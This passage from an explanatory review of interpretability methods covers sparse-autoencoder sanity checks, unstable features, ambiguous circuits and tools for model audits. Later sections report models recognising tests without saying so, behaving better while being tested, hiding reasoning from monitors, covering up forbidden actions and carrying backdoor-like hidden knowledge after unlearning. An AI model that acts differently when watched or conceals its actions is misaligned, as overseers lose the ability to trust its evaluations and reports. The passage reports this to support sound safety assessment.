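*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature becomes active. A third, less strict version could adjust its feature directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

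| Measure | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Every version of these baselines still trains some of the SAE's weights. The softer version, which came closest on reconstruction and descriptions, also has more room to learn than its limit of 0.8 suggests. A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts a meaningful direction at right angles to it meets the limit exactly. Its similarity to the meaningful direction is 0.6, whereas two random directions in more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Even so, the close scores show that these measures can't distinguish a good dictionary from a much worse one.

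A synthetic test avoids that difficulty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 invented features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another popular type recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the three other types tested recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the features they missed were rare.

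Assessors are often looking for rare features. Dangerous requests may make up a tiny fraction of a model's training text, so a dictionary can omit whatever the model uses to process them with almost no effect on the dictionary's average score. The D-Scope dictionaries for image generators had the same weakness, combining excellent reconstruction with very few usable features.

### The same data, different features

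Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, maximizing total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors gave the same pair, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

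In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of features were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, 42 per cent were shared. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were hard to describe, but some were clear. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. If an assessor searches an SAE for a feature that represents a dangerous concept and finds none, an SAE trained from another starting point might have one.

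Agreement depends on the type of SAE, since Paulo and Belrose themselves found more with the older L1 rule than with TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers should prioritise consistency, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries by choosing the design carefully. That average isn't directly comparable with a figure of 30 per cent shared. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would count as shared.

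*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a more basic explanation. Its synthetic test had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Separately trained SAEs consistently found the 80 features and the plane, but they found different features within the plane each time, because many pairs of directions can describe the points in a plane equally well.

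An assessor could then report a stable group of features instead of a single one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. This is reassuring for typical text but less so for unusual behaviour, because the least stable features tend to be rare.

More training data also makes SAE features more stable. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference level at 5 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that the features are stable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a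 review of the field, recommends reporting feature stability as well as reconstruction.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Changing the features changes the vocabulary of an explanation. A network can also support two different accounts in the same vocabulary. Suppose it has to detect whether a prompt names exactly one of two animals, a cat and a dog. It has four neurons: $p$ is 1 if the prompt names at least one animal, $q$ if it names both, $r$ if it names only the cat, and $s$ if it names only the dog. The network computes

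$$y = \tfrac12(p-q) + \tfrac12(r+s)$$

and answers "yes" if $y$ is above 0.25.

| Animals named | Whole network | Only p and q | Only r and s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons is enough to get every answer right. Someone who found $p$ and $q$ would say that the network looks for any animal and then rules out the case of two, while someone who found $r$ and $s$ would say that it looks for each animal separately. The necessity test reveals the problem, because removing either pair changes no answers. But a researcher who tested only the circuit's sufficiency would have no reason to keep looking.

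Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* They trained very small networks on logical functions like this one and listed all the candidate explanations. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network by the standard causal tests.

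They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict and control a model. In the example, both accounts predict every answer correctly, so either will do for prediction. But the choice matters for control, because deleting $p$ and $q$ would not stop the behaviour. It is also unclear how the problem changes with model size. A large model has far more candidate circuits, but its behaviour on varied text also rules out far more of them.

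### Is complete understanding the wrong goal?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that better tests won't make mechanistic interpretability succeed. They point out that years of research have produced methods that attracted great interest and then disappointed. They think this is because large neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to simple mechanisms that a person could follow.

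Hendrycks and Hiscott base part of their argument on size. A model's weights may fill a terabyte, while an explanation a person can understand is many millions of times shorter. If the model's abilities depend on all that detail, a short explanation has to leave most of it out. They recommend working from the top down instead, by studying how a model represents concepts such as honesty across many neurons and learning to control those representations. Weather forecasters similarly describe a storm by its pressure and wind without tracking individual molecules.

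Assessing one behaviour doesn't require a short account of the whole model. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the error in the weight-sparse model's bracket circuit could be predicted from a simple average. The argument about size leaves room for such partial explanations, but it rules out some promises people have made for them, such as a full list of features that would prove a model will never lie.

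Top-down methods have the same problems. A direction for "honesty" can respond to talk about honesty without making the model honest, and it needs the same four tests as any circuit. Whether anyone has run those tests matters more to an assessor than whether the work was top-down or bottom-up.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved some way towards the critics' position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe, with frequent experiments to check whether the work is useful. Other researchers, including those who defend neurons as the natural units, still pursue fuller decompositions.

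### What inspectors use

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities, mentioned earlier. Lindsey writes that the team now works on finding out why models misbehave and on monitoring them for misaligned behaviour they don't put into words. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how a model reaches its answers. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, inspectors have a greater need for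 tools that read activations.

The other reason is that there is now more to investigate. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, and they might not learn that from a complete list of its parts. The urgency of these investigations would justify the change of priorities even if full decomposition were possible.

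Some newer tools produce text that an inspector can read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

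That training does not reward a description for being true. A misleading phrase could survive if it helped the second model rebuild the activation, so even a fluent description needs checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents try to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents given the tool did better than those without it.

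### When internal evidence changed a conclusion

The audit of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows why a model's unspoken awareness of being tested matters. Nanda and colleagues report that the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. From this result alone, an assessor might have concluded that the problem was solved.

But the model often recognised the tests as artificial. Lindsey's team looked for directions in its activations that represented being in a test, and suppressed them while the tests ran. Misbehaviour then reappeared at a low rate. The perfect score had therefore depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested, which made the score a less reliable guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

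This experiment needed a direction that affects behaviour, not one that is merely active during tests, but it didn't need a complete explanation of the model. A large change to the activations in any direction can disrupt a model, so suppressing random directions is an essential comparison. The result doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because suppressing part of its activations puts it in an unusual state.

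Shone and Dunlap report a case in which the internal evidence contradicts a test score. Developers sometimes retrain a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and treat a lower score on a multiple-choice test about subjects such as cyberattacks as a sign of success. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly available models before and after such training, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger a different response. The difference is crucial when deciding whether to release a model's weights, since an attacker may be able to recover hidden knowledge.

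### Bias in an image generator

Image generators have been assessed this way much less often. One of the closest examples is *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), in which Shi and colleagues looked inside diffusion models for the sources of social bias. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by their estimated effect on an attribute such as gender, then strengthened or weakened the highest-ranked ones. This shifted the balance of that attribute among the generated people while largely preserving image quality.

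The intervention shows that the selected features can control the bias, but not that the bias normally comes from them, just as a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. In a text-to-image model, a stereotype could also arise in the text encoder, long before the features that draw a face become active. To find out, an assessor would have to remove the features and measure how much bias remains on occupations that weren't used to select them.

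Simple counting measures the bias more precisely than any feature analysis in the studies described here. If 800 of 1,000 pictures of engineers show men, the model's true rate for that prompt is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 80 per cent, apart from labelling errors. Looking inside the model is more useful when the company wants to know why the figure is 80 per cent, or whether a repair that worked for engineers will also work for nurses.
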